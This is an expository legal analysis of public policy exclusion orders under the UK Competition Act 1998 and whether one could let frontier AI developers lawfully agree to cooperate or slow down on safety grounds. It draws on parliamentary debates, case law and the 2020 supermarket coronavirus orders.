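# Public policy exclusion orders under the UK Competition Act 1998 and coordination among frontier AI developers

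## The ban on anti-competitive agreements and the ways out of it

A public policy exclusion order is UK legislation in which a government minister excludes an agreement between businesses from the country's ban on anti-competitive agreements. Ministers have made such orders for fuel suppliers, for weapons programmes and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, for supermarkets and ferry operators. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The question here is whether an order could make it lawful for these rivals to agree, on safety grounds, to cooperate or to slow down together. This question gained practical importance in 2026, when there were calls for a slowdown.

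A minister has nothing to lift unless the agreement breaks the ban in the first place, so the ban has to come first.

### What section 2 prohibits

Section 2 of the *Competition Act 1998* contains the ban, which it calls "the Chapter I prohibition". The current wording, in force since 1 January 2025, covers agreements between "undertakings", decisions by associations of undertakings, and "concerted practices". Any of these is unlawful if it may affect trade within the UK and its object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition there. The ban also covers some agreements that businesses carry out wholly abroad. The Act separately bans abuse of a dominant market position. This ban, the Chapter II prohibition, can apply to a powerful company acting alone.

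In its *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition regulator, explains how it applies these terms to agreements between competitors. An undertaking is any person or body engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form and however it is funded. An AI developer controlled by a non-profit foundation is therefore an undertaking if it sells access to its models. A company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one undertaking, so a decision by Google to slow its own AI laboratory would not be an agreement. The parties need not already be competing, because the ban also protects potential competition where a company has a real and concrete possibility of entering the market.

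The CMA considers that an agreement exists once two or more undertakings have expressed a common will to cooperate. In a concerted practice, the companies have reached no agreement, but they knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition and then behave on the market accordingly. If the heads of two AI companies told each other over dinner that they were in no hurry to release their next models, and both companies then held back, the lack of a signed document would be a poor defence. The ban also covers decisions by associations, including trade bodies, so developers could not avoid it by having an industry association adopt a policy of delay for them.

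"Object or effect" means there are two ways to prove a breach. Some agreements are by nature so harmful to competition that nobody has to prove their effect on the market. Courts interpret this category strictly, and first look at an agreement's terms, its objectives and its economic and legal context. The CMA's examples of what regulators and courts have put in this category include price fixing, market sharing, bid rigging, the exchange of competitively sensitive information, agreements to limit output or sales, and payments to a competitor to delay launching a competing product. For any other agreement, proving a breach requires comparing the market with the one that would have existed without the agreement, and showing an appreciable negative effect on price, output, quality, variety or innovation. Agreements between competitors with a combined market share of 10% or less usually don't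 meet this test for an appreciable effect, but the threshold doesn't protect agreements that restrict competition by object. The leading AI developers' combined share is probably too high for them to rely on it.

Section 2 also lists examples of the agreements it covers, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment". A slowdown agreement, meaning an agreement among rival developers to delay, cap or pause the development or release of more capable models, fits those words closely. It limits technical development, and a cap on training spending would also limit investment. Developers who signed one could not plausibly argue that Parliament had only price cartels in mind.

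In 2021, the European Commission decided its first cartel case based on limits to technical development, under EU treaty wording that matches the UK ban. It found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over technology for cleaning the exhaust of new diesel cars, and it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million (DW, *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*, 2021). The companies had agreed to postpone introducing the technology, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the case was the first of its kind.

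The decision may not fully carry over to AI. It does not bind UK courts, which inherited EU case law only as it stood at the end of 2020. The facts also differ, because the carmakers had held back something that would have made the air cleaner. *Uncharted legal territory*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, notes that the Commission presented the case as a contribution to the Green Deal, its environmental programme. AI developers would argue that they were holding back something dangerous.

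That difference probably matters less at this stage than the developers would hope. A court would consider the safety case, because an agreement's objectives form part of the assessment, but a safety motive would not by itself take a slowdown agreement outside the ban. The CMA does not need to find a bad intention, and an agreement can restrict competition by object even when that is not its only aim. One of the judgments the CMA cites concerned a scheme among Irish beef processors to reduce overcapacity in their industry. The parties may also point to benefits for competition, if they can demonstrate them and the benefits are significant enough, but fewer AI accidents would be a different kind of benefit.

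### What follows from a breach

An agreement that breaks the ban is void. If one developer in a slowdown agreement broke ranks and released its model, the others could not go to court to hold it to its promise. (Where a court can cut out the unlawful terms cleanly, the rest of a contract may survive, but in a slowdown agreement the unlawful term would be most of the contract.)

Under section 36 of the Act, the CMA can also fine each business that broke the ban intentionally or negligently up to 10% of its turnover. When setting the fine, the CMA must consider how serious the breach was and how to deter others. It can also direct the parties to stop, and since January 2025 it has been able to fine a business that ignores such a direction without reasonable excuse. That fine can be a fixed sum of up to 5% of turnover, up to 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay, or both.

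A recent case concerned advertising and recycling rather than the prices of what the companies sold. The CMA announced fines totalling £77,688,917 for ten car manufacturers and two trade bodies in *Car industry settles competition law case* in April 2025. The manufacturers had agreed not to compete in their advertising over how recyclable their cars were, and had colluded to avoid paying other firms to recycle their customers' scrap cars. The total included a 20% discount for settling. Mercedes-Benz paid no fine because it had reported the conduct, according to the CMA's case page, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*. Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, had escaped a fine in the EU emissions case in the same way. Any party to a secret slowdown agreement would also have the option of reporting it to avoid a fine, which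 would make the agreement unstable as well as unlawful.

People and businesses that lost money can also claim damages under section 47A before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. They need not wait for the CMA, since the section covers alleged breaches as well as proven ones. The sums can be large. Law360's *CAT Says £56M Cartel Distribution Plan Maximizes Take-Up* reports that the tribunal approved a plan for distributing a £56 million class action settlement to consumers and businesses affected by a price-fixing cartel in vehicle shipping. A business customer of an AI developer might bring a similar claim over a slowdown, but it would have to show what it had lost by not getting a model that no developer had finished building.

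### Four ways in which cooperation can be lawful

**No restriction of competition.** Much cooperation between rivals falls outside the ban. For example, two AI developers might jointly pay for a public test of whether models give dangerous help with biology, while each stays free to build, price and release its models as it likes. In *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025), a short guide for companies, the CMA accepts that many collaborations raise no competition concerns and many are good for competition. Companies will also generally be safe if they could not have carried out a project separately, unless a less restrictive form of cooperation would have been enough. The law also allows a restriction on one party's freedom if a harmless joint project would be impossible without it, but not if the project would only be more difficult or less profitable.

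An agreement that restricts competition is exempt if it meets four conditions in section 9 of the Act. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress; give consumers a fair share of the benefit; contain only restrictions that are indispensable to that benefit; and leave the parties no possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products. Two drug companies might qualify by pooling complementary research to bring patients a medicine sooner than either could alone. Companies claiming the exemption must prove that they meet the conditions, and the CMA expects cogent empirical evidence. The exemption can lapse if the facts change and the conditions are no longer met.

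A **block exemption** covers a whole category of agreements that are likely to satisfy section 9. The CMA can recommend one to the Secretary of State after publishing its proposal and considering the responses. The Secretary of State may then make a block exemption order, with or without changes. Companies whose agreement meets the order's terms need not assess it against the four conditions themselves. Two manufacturers running a joint research project, for instance, can rely on the research and development order, which came into force on 1 January 2023. Other block exemptions cover specialisation in production, technology licences and some agreements between suppliers and their customers.

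Section 3 of the Act excludes certain agreements from the Chapter I prohibition through three schedules. Schedule 1 covers mergers, Schedule 2 covers agreements subject to competition scrutiny under other laws, and Schedule 3 covers planning obligations and various general exclusions. Paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 contains the power to make exclusion orders. It lets the Secretary of State exclude an agreement, or agreements of a particular description, for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In March 2020, for example, the Secretary of State used this power to let supermarkets coordinate during the pandemic.

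Ministers can also amend Schedule 3 under section 3 to add a standing exclusion, but only for agreements that generally do not harm competition, or that are generally better dealt with under the rules on dominance or the Enterprise Act 2002, which covers mergers and markets. Paragraph 7 has no such condition, so a minister can use it for an agreement that plainly restricts competition.

### Consumer benefit or public policy

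The case for using an exclusion order on AI depends on how exclusions differ from exemptions. Either makes an agreement lawful under the Chapter I prohibition, but an exemption is based on economic benefits to consumers, while an exclusion is based on a minister's view of public policy.

Companies that rely on the section 9 exemption, rather than on an exclusion order, bear the risk of misjudging whether it applies. Until 1 May 2004 they could notify an agreement to the regulator and ask for an individual exemption, and the regulator could not fine them for what they did under the agreement while it considered the request. Companies now decide for themselves whether they meet section 9, and may learn years later from the CMA or a court that they were wrong. The CMA offers informal guidance on environmental sustainability agreements, and in *Collaborating with other businesses* it invites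 companies to write in if legal uncertainty is deterring useful cooperation, but it warns that it is unlikely to be able to act in every case and cannot give legal advice. An exclusion order can settle the matter in advance for any agreement within its terms, which is valuable to a board deciding whether to sign an agreement that could expose the company to a fine of a tenth of its turnover.

The difference also affects whose interests count. The CMA takes "consumers" in section 9 to mean the direct and indirect users of the products that an agreement covers, from businesses that buy them as an input to the final customer. These users must receive enough of the benefit to make up for the harm that the restriction does them. Sharing information about a dangerous flaw might pass that test, since users would get safer models. A slowdown agreement is harder to justify this way. Users would wait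 longer for better models, while the main benefit claimed by supporters, a lower risk of catastrophe, would go to everybody, including people who don't use AI. Developers could try to prove that their own customers gained enough from the lower risk to make up for the delay, but they would need empirical evidence about a disaster that had not happened. A minister using paragraph 7 would not need that proof and could weigh the safety of the general public directly.

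## The minister's power in Schedule 3

Paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 to the *Competition Act 1998*, headed "Public policy", lets a minister weigh public safety directly. Parliament had not amended its five short sub-paragraphs by June 2024. Better Regulation's *Repeal of exclusions relating to the European Coal and Steel Community* (2024) reproduces a section of that year's competition legislation that deleted the next paragraph, on coal and steel, but did not change paragraph 7. A minister drafting an order for AI developers would therefore start from the wording MPs debated in 1998.

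### What the government told Parliament

The Conservatives included the power in a draft Bill in August 1996, before the Labour government that passed the Act took office. By 8 July 1998 they were in opposition, and one of their MPs, Andrew Lansley, had tabled an amendment to delete it. In Parliament's official record, Hansard's *HC Deb 08 July 1998 vol 315 cc1169-73* (1998), Lansley complained that the government had introduced the paragraph "as a catch-all, or perhaps I should say a catch-nothing". His colleague John Redwood called it a "substantial loophole".

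Lansley's difficulty was that ministers had already told a committee of MPs that they had no intention of using the power. If so, he asked, why have it, and if they did mean to use it, when? He added that the European treaty had no parallel provision. (This still matters. Much of the Act follows European wording, and decades of European judgments help to interpret it, but there are none on "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy".)

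According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1998), the minister who replied said that the test was "a high hurdle to surmount" and that ministers could use the power only in rare circumstances. The minister called it a "reserve" power and a "necessary safeguard", and said the government had no present plans to use it. The argument for keeping it was that even Lansley might one day see exceptional and compelling reasons to lift the ban, and without paragraph 7 the ban would still apply. The opposition did not press the amendment to a vote.

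The minister gave no example of a case that would meet the test. Redwood, who wanted to delete a separate exclusion for public services, came closest to giving one. When the minister objected that the deletion would endanger the uniform price of posting a letter, Redwood replied that the public policy power could protect it instead. That would have meant using paragraph 7 for a permanent arrangement when there was no emergency. The government preferred to keep the separate exclusion.

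A court may not give the debate much weight. Since *Pepper v Hart* in 1992, judges have been able to consult ministers' statements to Parliament when an Act is ambiguous, but they are wary of using them to narrow a discretionary power. In *Spath Holme*, a 2000 case about a power to cap rents, Lord Bingham thought such a statement would count only if a minister had categorically assured Parliament that the government would not use the power in a given situation. The phrase "a high hurdle" describes the test and falls well short of such an assurance. The debate is good evidence that paragraph 7 was meant for rare cases, but it gives little help in deciding which ones.

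### What the minister must decide

The Secretary of State must be "satisfied" that the reasons exist, so a minister makes this judgment rather than the CMA or a court. In UK statutes, "Secretary of State" means any minister with that title. The technology secretary could therefore legally make an order about AI, although competition law is normally the business secretary's responsibility.

The Act defines neither "exceptional" nor "compelling". On an ordinary reading, a case could meet one requirement and fail the other. A royal wedding is exceptional, but it would hardly be a compelling reason to let hotels fix their prices. Lowering energy bills might be a compelling aim, but it is not exceptional, because every government has that aim every year. Lansley told the Commons that MPs had recently debated whether ministers should need "compelling" or "exceptional" reasons before using an order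 to amend an Act that breached human rights. Parliament settled on "compelling" for what became the Human Rights Act but kept both words in the Competition Act.

The reasons must also be reasons "why the Chapter I prohibition ought not to apply". This may be the hardest part of the test for AI developers. The minister would need to be satisfied that the prohibition was hindering something that would reduce the danger from advanced AI, not just that the danger was exceptional. The case for lifting the prohibition would be much weaker if the developers could take the same precautions separately, or if their agreement already qualified for exemption under section 9.

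Paragraph 7 does not require the minister to find that there is an emergency, or to show that consumers will gain or that the order restricts competition as little as possible. An order may be permanent. Where an exemption has to meet detailed conditions, paragraph 7 relies on the words "exceptional and compelling" to limit the minister's power. This test is still much stricter than the one in paragraph 6, which lets a minister exclude agreements where that would be "appropriate" to avoid a conflict with the UK's international obligations.

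### What an order can cover

An order can exclude "a particular agreement" or "any agreement of a particular description". A minister might name a particular contract that three AI developers had already drafted, or might describe a type of agreement, such as one between companies training models above a stated amount of computing power to warn each other about dangerous capabilities. Companies could then make new agreements that fitted the description without needing another order. A description suits a fast-moving industry better, but loose drafting would also protect deals the minister never meant to cover.

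Under section 2(5) of the *Competition Act 1998*, provisions about agreements generally also apply to concerted practices and to decisions by associations of businesses. An order could therefore probably protect informal coordination or a policy adopted by an AI industry body.

Some agreements will be only partly within an order. Suppose an order covers the exchange of safety test results, and two developers sign an agreement that covers both test results and the timing of product launches. The terms on launch timing would still be subject to competition law. Under an amendment that the Commons accepted on the same night in 1998, now section 59(2), the CMA may also take the protected terms into account when it judges the rest. It could use the exchange of test results as evidence of how the companies came to coordinate their launches.

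Paragraph 7(2) lets the minister exclude agreements "only in specified circumstances", meaning those specified in the order. The minister can use these circumstances to add safeguards that the paragraph lacks. For example, an order might protect AI developers only between two dates, or only after an independent evaluator had reported that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The ban would apply again once the parties were outside those circumstances.

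Paragraph 7(3) also lets the minister back-date an order by providing that the ban "is to be deemed never to have applied" to the agreement. If developers found a severe flaw on a Monday, agreed that day to withhold the affected models, and obtained an order on the Friday, the order could cover the four days in between. Without such a provision, an order would protect them only from the day it took effect. Relying on a back-dated order would be reckless, since the developers would be in breach until the minister acted, and the minister might refuse. Back-dating would also defeat claims by customers who had already lost money, so a court would probably want clear words and a good reason for it.

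The last two sub-paragraphs give the minister a similar power over the Chapter II prohibition, the ban on abuse of a dominant position. An order lifting the ban on agreements does not lift the ban on abuse, so the minister must separately be satisfied that there are exceptional and compelling reasons to do that too. Because a dominant company can break the Chapter II prohibition alone, this kind of order excludes "particular circumstances" instead of agreements, and the minister may again back-date it for specified conduct. AI developers might need one if, for example, a dominant company cut off customers' access to a model as part of a joint safety plan.

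The minister can use an order under paragraph 7 to allow rivals to coordinate, but not to make any of them join an agreement or stay in it. However, the order would stop the Act from making the agreement void, so a developer that had promised to wait could face a claim for breach of contract if it released its model early.

### How a minister makes an order

Exclusion orders are statutory instruments, which are laws that a minister makes under a power in an Act. Section 71 lists the powers under the Competition Act that need the affirmative procedure, in which both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft before the minister can make the instrument. Paragraph 7 is not on the list, so orders under it follow the negative procedure and stand unless either House votes to annul them.

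This is light scrutiny. Each House has 40 days to object, the order may already be in force by then, and the Commons last annulled an instrument in 1979. Even if a House voted to annul the order, anything the companies had already done under it would remain valid. Legislation from 2024 changed section 71 so that a minister can choose the affirmative procedure for an instrument that needs only the negative one. For an order as contentious as one permitting an AI slowdown, the affirmative procedure might be worth the delay, because both Houses would have approved the order in advance.

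The government's reasoning in 1998 does not fit easily with the lighter procedure. A minister defended that procedure for a different power, over the regulator's procedural rules, by citing a parliamentary committee's guidance from 1972–73. According to Hansard, the guidance was that the affirmative procedure might normally suit powers "substantially affecting provisions of Acts of Parliament". An exclusion order does not alter the text of the Competition Act, but it removes the Act's main prohibition for the companies it covers, which is arguably a bigger change than many textual amendments. The most likely defence of the lighter procedure is that a reserve power is useful only if a minister can use it quickly.

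Leaving out the CMA also appeals because it is faster. For a block exemption order, the Secretary of State needs the CMA's recommendation and must take the CMA's comments into account before modifying it. Under paragraph 7, the minister can make an exclusion order without asking the CMA, or against its advice, and has no duty under the Act to consult customers or rival companies. A sensible minister would still talk to the CMA, which knows how companies use permitted cooperation as cover for cooperation that isn't permitted. But if the minister chose not to, nobody independent would have examined the developers' evidence before the order took effect.

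The CMA also has less control after an exclusion order is made than after a block exemption order, which can impose conditions and let the CMA cancel the exemption for a particular agreement that does not deserve it. Ministers built similar controls into other exclusions in the Act. During the Bill's committee stage in the House of Lords (*HL Deb 13 November 1997 vol 583 cc325-56*, 1997), the minister Lord Simon said the regulator would be able to withdraw the exclusion for some mergers because companies might disguise an anti-competitive agreement as a merger. Paragraph 7 has no withdrawal mechanism of its own. If an AI safety agreement turned into a cartel while staying within the wording of the order, the usual remedy would be for the minister to amend or revoke the order.

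### The power to add a standing exclusion

Under section 3(3), the Secretary of State can also add a new exclusion to Schedule 3 itself. This power is limited mainly to agreements that generally do not harm competition, and its procedure is stricter because both Houses of Parliament must first approve the order.

Paragraph 9, for example, contains a standing exclusion for farming. In the same Lords debate, peers worried that the ban would catch farmers' co-operatives, and Lord Simon said that the National Farmers Union and the Federation of Agricultural Co-operatives had asked for an exclusion. In its current form, the exclusion lets recognised groups of producers plan production and negotiate supply contracts for their members, subject to conditions. The CMA can withdraw it from an agreement that would restrict competition substantially and without justification. Parliament wrote the farming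 exclusion into the Act, but a minister could use section 3 to add others for agreements that met the test.

The minister might be able to add an exclusion for sharing technical information about AI safety, if the minister concluded that such agreements do not usually harm competition. That reasoning would not support an exclusion for slowdown agreements, because their purpose is to restrict what rivals develop or sell. The minister also could not use section 3 to relax the "exceptional and compelling" test in paragraph 7, because the power to amend Schedule 3 covers only paragraphs 1 and 9 and exclusions that ministers have added. Relaxing that test would require an Act of Parliament.

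### How a court could review an order

The Competition Act provides no appeal against an exclusion order, so opponents would have to seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. In England and Wales they would need a sufficient interest in the matter and would have to apply promptly, within three months at the latest. A smaller AI company left out of the agreement would probably qualify, and a large business customer might too. No court appears to have ruled on the validity of an exclusion order, so the guidance comes from cases about other powers.

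The order must stay within the words of paragraph 7. An order that forced developers to pause would be unlawful because it would go beyond them, and one that excluded "any agreement about AI" might be too broad to count as a "particular description". The minister must also have decided that there are exceptional and compelling reasons to lift the ban, which is different from deciding that a slowdown would be good for the country.

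The word "satisfied" gives the minister wide discretion, but judges can still review the basis for the minister's conclusion. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, an education minister could intervene if "satisfied" that a local council was acting unreasonably over its schools. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found no proper basis for the minister's conclusion. It held that judges could check whether the facts needed for the judgment existed and whether the minister had taken them into account. A minister making an order for AI would therefore need evidence of the danger and of how the ban was preventing companies from reducing it.

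A claimant could also argue that the decision was irrational, meaning so unreasonable that no sensible minister could have reached it. This would be difficult because judges give ministers wide discretion on forecasts and national security, and disagreement among experts about catastrophic risk would not by itself make it irrational to side with those who are worried. A claim of unfairness might have a better chance, but only on particular facts. Ministers do not usually have to consult before making legislation unless an Act requires it, or the government has promised to consult or has an established practice of doing so.

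Lastly, ministers must use a power for the purpose for which Parliament gave it. In the leading case, *Padfield* (1968), which arose from dairy farmers' complaints about milk prices, the House of Lords held that a minister could not use a discretion to frustrate the policy of the Act that created it. The principle is slightly awkward to apply here, because the Competition Act exists to protect competition and paragraph 7 lets ministers set that aim aside. A court would probably look for a genuine public policy reason behind the order. If the documents showed that the real aim was to protect the profits of a favoured AI company, the order would be at serious risk of being quashed. But it would not matter much that nobody was thinking about AI in 1998. In *Spath Holme*, the House of Lords rejected the landlords' argument that ministers could cap rents only to fight general inflation, the problem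 that had originally prompted the power.

The worst outcome for the developers would be a court quashing the order after they had acted on it. An unlawful order is normally treated as never having had effect, so their agreement would be exposed to the ban from the start. Since 2022, courts in England and Wales can delay a quashing order or limit its retrospective effect, and companies that had relied on the exclusion in good faith would have a strong case for that protection. But protection would not be certain, so even a published order leaves some legal risk.

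### Limits in the trade agreement with the EU

Article 359 of the UK's 2020 Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the EU (in the copy published by the law firm Travers Smith) also requires each side to have a law against anti-competitive agreements. Each side may provide for exemptions in pursuit of "legitimate public policy objectives", but the exemptions must be transparent and proportionate to those objectives. "Exemptions" has a wider meaning here than in section 9 of the Competition Act and would include exclusion orders.

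The first condition should be easy to meet. The treaty's preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, lists public health and safety among its examples of legitimate objectives, and preventing an AI catastrophe would fit either. Publishing the order would largely achieve transparency, although an order that named an agreement but kept its terms secret would be harder to defend.

The treaty's proportionality requirement has no equivalent in paragraph 7. A minister might have compelling reasons to let AI developers delay one dangerous type of model for three months, but the requirement would still count against an order that let them stop all development indefinitely. The competition chapter also obliges each side to apply its law without discriminating by nationality or ownership, according to an earlier copy from Travers Smith. An order open only to British-owned developers would be hard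 to reconcile with that obligation, and would be of little use because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American.

These limits are hard to enforce. The treaty's arbitration system does not cover the competition chapter, so the EU could protest about a disproportionate order but could not take the UK to arbitration for breaching that chapter. It is uncertain how far a company could rely on the limits in a UK court. A further agreement, signed on 25 February 2026, supplements the treaty and, according to VBB's *EU-UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed* (2026), formalises cooperation between the two sides' competition authorities. The text published by the UK Government (2026) presents information sharing as a way to make enforcement more effective. That could matter to developers with a British exclusion order, because the European Commission could still investigate them under EU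 law.

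## Groceries: the supermarket orders of 2020

No court has ruled on exclusion orders, so the best guide to what "exceptional and compelling" means is how ministers have used the power. In 2020 they used it twice to let supermarkets work together on food supplies. The March order responded to a crisis that shoppers could already see, while the December order was a precaution against one that might never happen.

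### The shortages of March 2020

In early March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, shoppers in the UK stockpiled toilet rolls, hand sanitiser, dried pasta, rice, tinned food and long-life milk. The supermarkets soon began to coordinate, as Asda later told the government in its *Notification under Article 8 of the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus)* (2020). From 6 March, eleven chains shared information about stocks and shortages in discussions hosted by the environment department (Defra) and the British Retail Consortium, a trade body. From 10 March, five of the chains limited how much of the most popular products each customer could buy. The Prime Minister joined calls with the supermarkets on 20 and 21 March.

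This was legally risky. The chains were exchanging sensitive information and agreeing to limit sales, and both are on the CMA's list of restrictions by object. Having ministers on the calls did not protect them, because government encouragement does not lift the ban. Some supermarkets asked whether they could cooperate, according to the law firm Bristows in *COVID-19* (2020), and on 19 March the government announced that it would relax the law. George Eustice, the environment secretary, said retailers would be able to "work together on their contingency plans" and share resources.

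The CMA promised not to take action against temporary cooperation that the crisis made necessary, but it pointed out that consumers and other businesses could still sue for damages. An exclusion order would protect the cooperating businesses from both CMA action and damages claims.

### An order made in an afternoon

Paul Scully, a junior business minister, made *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* at 1 pm on 27 March. The government laid it before Parliament at 2.30 pm, and it came into force the next day. By convention, at least 21 days should pass between laying an instrument and bringing it into force. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy explained the hurry in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2020): demand was unprecedented, and waiting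 would have delayed necessary work. It held no formal consultation for the same reason. It also did without a full impact assessment, because it expected this emergency legislation to last less than a year. (In one place the memorandum cites the power as "paragraph 3 of Schedule 7" instead of paragraph 7 of Schedule 3, a sign of how fast officials were working.)

The order contains only a statement that the Secretary of State was satisfied that the legal test was met. In the memorandum, the department explained that the outbreak was straining the supply chain and that an effective response needed coordination that would ordinarily break competition law. The department accepted that companies might learn how their competitors operated, which could weaken competition later, but judged that disruption to food supplies would be much worse. It offered no evidence that the supermarkets could not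 have coped separately. Few people would have asked for any in March 2020, but a minister acting on a danger that the public could not see for itself would probably have to explain more.

### Who could agree, and on what

The order protected agreements within two groups of businesses. "Groceries-chain suppliers" were retailers selling groceries to consumers in the UK and their suppliers anywhere in the world. The definition included businesses actively trying to enter the trade, so a wholesaler that had lost its restaurant customers could take part. "Logistics service providers" were businesses that handled delivery, storage or maintenance for retailers and their suppliers. Each agreement had to be between two or more members of the same group, so the order did not cover an agreement between one supermarket and one haulage firm, although such contracts seldom restrict competition.

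The order let supermarkets agree to ration "groceries", which included food, alcohol, pet food, toiletries, cleaning products and medicines sold without a prescription. It left out many other things that supermarkets sell, such as petrol, clothing, newspapers, birthday cards, toys and tobacco.

Retailers and their suppliers could coordinate on eight "qualifying activities", the kinds of cooperation that the order listed and could therefore protect:

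- limiting how much of a product each customer could buy;
- sharing staff or facilities, or bringing in workers from other industries;
- deciding which products to supply, including by simplifying specifications;
- telling each other about daily stocks and shortages;
- sharing information about the services that logistics companies were providing;
- helping particular groups, such as critical workers and clinically vulnerable people, for example with priority deliveries or reserved shopping hours;
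- closing stores temporarily or changing their opening hours;
- supplying areas that were especially vulnerable to shortages.

Logistics providers could coordinate in five ways: by sharing labour or facilities, and by exchanging information about available labour, storage capacity, storage services for groceries, and the capacity, type and destination of delivery vehicles.

Several of these activities are central to how supermarkets compete. Shoppers choose between supermarkets partly by what they stock and when they are open, and the order let rivals coordinate both.

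The order was much stricter about prices. An activity did not qualify if it involved sharing any information about costs or pricing. Two chains could agree to limit customers to three packs of pasta, but neither could tell the other what it planned to charge for a pack or what it had paid. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy added that the order did not cover collusion on future business planning. That restriction is not in the order's text. The department inferred it from the requirement that every agreement be for the purpose of preventing or reducing disruption to grocery supplies for a reason relating to coronavirus.

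An agreement also could not restrict competition in any other way. Read literally, this condition meant that if two chains agreed on pasta limits and, in the same agreement, promised not to open shops near each other, they would lose protection for the pasta limits too. The department took a milder view of the same condition in its memorandum on the December order, the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2020), where it wrote that the extra activity would be unprotected. This implies that the rest of the agreement would be safe, but a careful company would not have relied on that.

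The March order left the ban on abuse of a dominant position in force. It applied retroactively to qualifying agreements made from 1 March onwards. Without that provision, the purchase limits the chains introduced on 10 March would have had no protection for their first 18 days. The limits began nine days before the government publicly promised to relax competition law.

### Notification and the public register

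To benefit from the order, companies had to notify the Secretary of State of an agreement within 14 days of making it, giving the names of the parties, the date and nature of the agreement, and the groceries it concerned. For agreements already in operation, the 14 days ran from 28 March. Companies that missed the deadline lost the exclusion, so they had a strong reason to disclose their agreements.

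The supermarkets' agreements did not need government approval. Asda wrote that it was notifying the government "to apply for an exclusion", but the order gave the minister no power to refuse one. Agreements that met the order's conditions were lawful, and appearing on a list did not protect any that failed to meet them.

The Secretary of State also had to publish a register of the notified agreements. Notification let the government monitor how companies used the exclusion, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard noted in *A summary of the government's response to date, 14 May 2020* (2020). The register, *Competition law exclusion orders relating to coronavirus (COVID-19)*, gave smaller rivals and customers a similar opportunity, but the government did not publish it until 21 May 2020, almost eight weeks after the order came into force.

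The entries for groceries are numbered up to 18. That is not a count of agreements, because one entry could cover several, and different companies notified overlapping cooperation. Asda's letter of 10 April, the fourth entry, covered four agreements:

| Agreement | Chains | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on stocks, shortages and logistics | Asda, Co-op, Morrisons, Sainsbury's, Tesco, Aldi, Lidl, Waitrose, Iceland, Ocado, M&S | 6 March |
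| Helping vulnerable customers | Asda, Co-op, Morrisons, Sainsbury's, Tesco, Waitrose | 9 March |
| Limiting purchases | Asda, Co-op, Morrisons, Sainsbury's, Tesco | 10 March |
| Changing opening hours | Asda, Co-op, Morrisons, Sainsbury's, Tesco | 23 March |

For the agreement on vulnerable customers, the government sent the chains data on people who needed help. Each chain matched the data against its home-delivery and loyalty-card members, then emailed the people it found, offering them priority delivery slots. The first batch of data arrived on 3 April. By 20 May, Iceland had listed itself alongside the original six chains in its own *Notification under Article 8* (2020). The eighteenth entry, Tesco's *Notification under Article 8* (2020), describes four chains using the same method in Northern Ireland from 13 May.

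The register did not show exactly what the supermarkets had agreed. Asda named toilet rolls, long-life milk, rice, pasta and soap as the main products for which the chains had considered limits, but did not give the limits or the new opening hours. The order required only "a description of the nature of the agreement", so Asda's description probably met the requirement.

Asda also explained that it was hard to tell where one agreement ended and the next began because the chains constantly adjusted their arrangements. It said it would notify again only if it did something clearly new or materially different. The coordination may therefore have continued after the eighteenth and last entry, dated 26 May. AI developers in constant contact about safety would have the same difficulty deciding what to notify and when.

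### How the March order ended

The March order had no fixed end date. It would last until the Secretary of State decided there was no longer a significant disruption, or a threat of one, and published a notice giving at least 28 days' warning.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks whether ministers' instruments are legally sound, objected to this arrangement in two other pandemic orders. These were an order on health services in Wales, in May 2020, and the dairy order, which the committee covered in its *Thirteenth Report of Session 2019–21* (2020). Each order went before Parliament, but it gave the minister a further power to decide how long the exclusion lasted by publishing a notice, which does not go before Parliament. The committee reported both orders for "doubtful vires", meaning it doubted whether the minister had the power to do this.

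The groceries order contained an identical clause, so the government corrected it as well. On 2 September Scully made the *Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions) (Amendment and Revocation) Order 2020*. It removed the notice procedure from 25 September, so that the exclusion would end only when a further statutory instrument revoked the groceries order. It also revoked the groceries order from 8 October, so the corrected version was in force for 13 days.

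The committee returned to the subject in July 2021 and called the presumption against sub-delegation a long-standing and important principle, according to a press notice in WiredGov's *Rule of law themes from the scrutiny of COVID-19 Regulations* (2021). An order for AI developers might raise the same objection if it switched on or off whenever a minister or an outside evaluator announced that a model was dangerous.

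The *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions)* (2020) says the exclusion could end because the exceptional and compelling reasons for it had "abated", which the department had discussed with the businesses concerned. The department chose 8 October to match the end of contracts to supply essential groceries to "shielded" people, whom the government had advised to stay at home because they were clinically vulnerable. Panic buying had eased much earlier, and Asda had reported in April that some chains were already lifting their purchase limits. By the autumn, the order was apparently kept mainly to get food to people who could not go out, yet it still permitted all eight activities.

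### The December order

Scully made a second groceries order, *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*, on 17 December. Coronavirus was still putting pressure on food supplies, and the transition period after the UK's withdrawal from the EU was about to end. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy called the order a contingency measure. It feared that the combination could briefly disrupt supplies and that a rush of shoppers could worsen the disruption.

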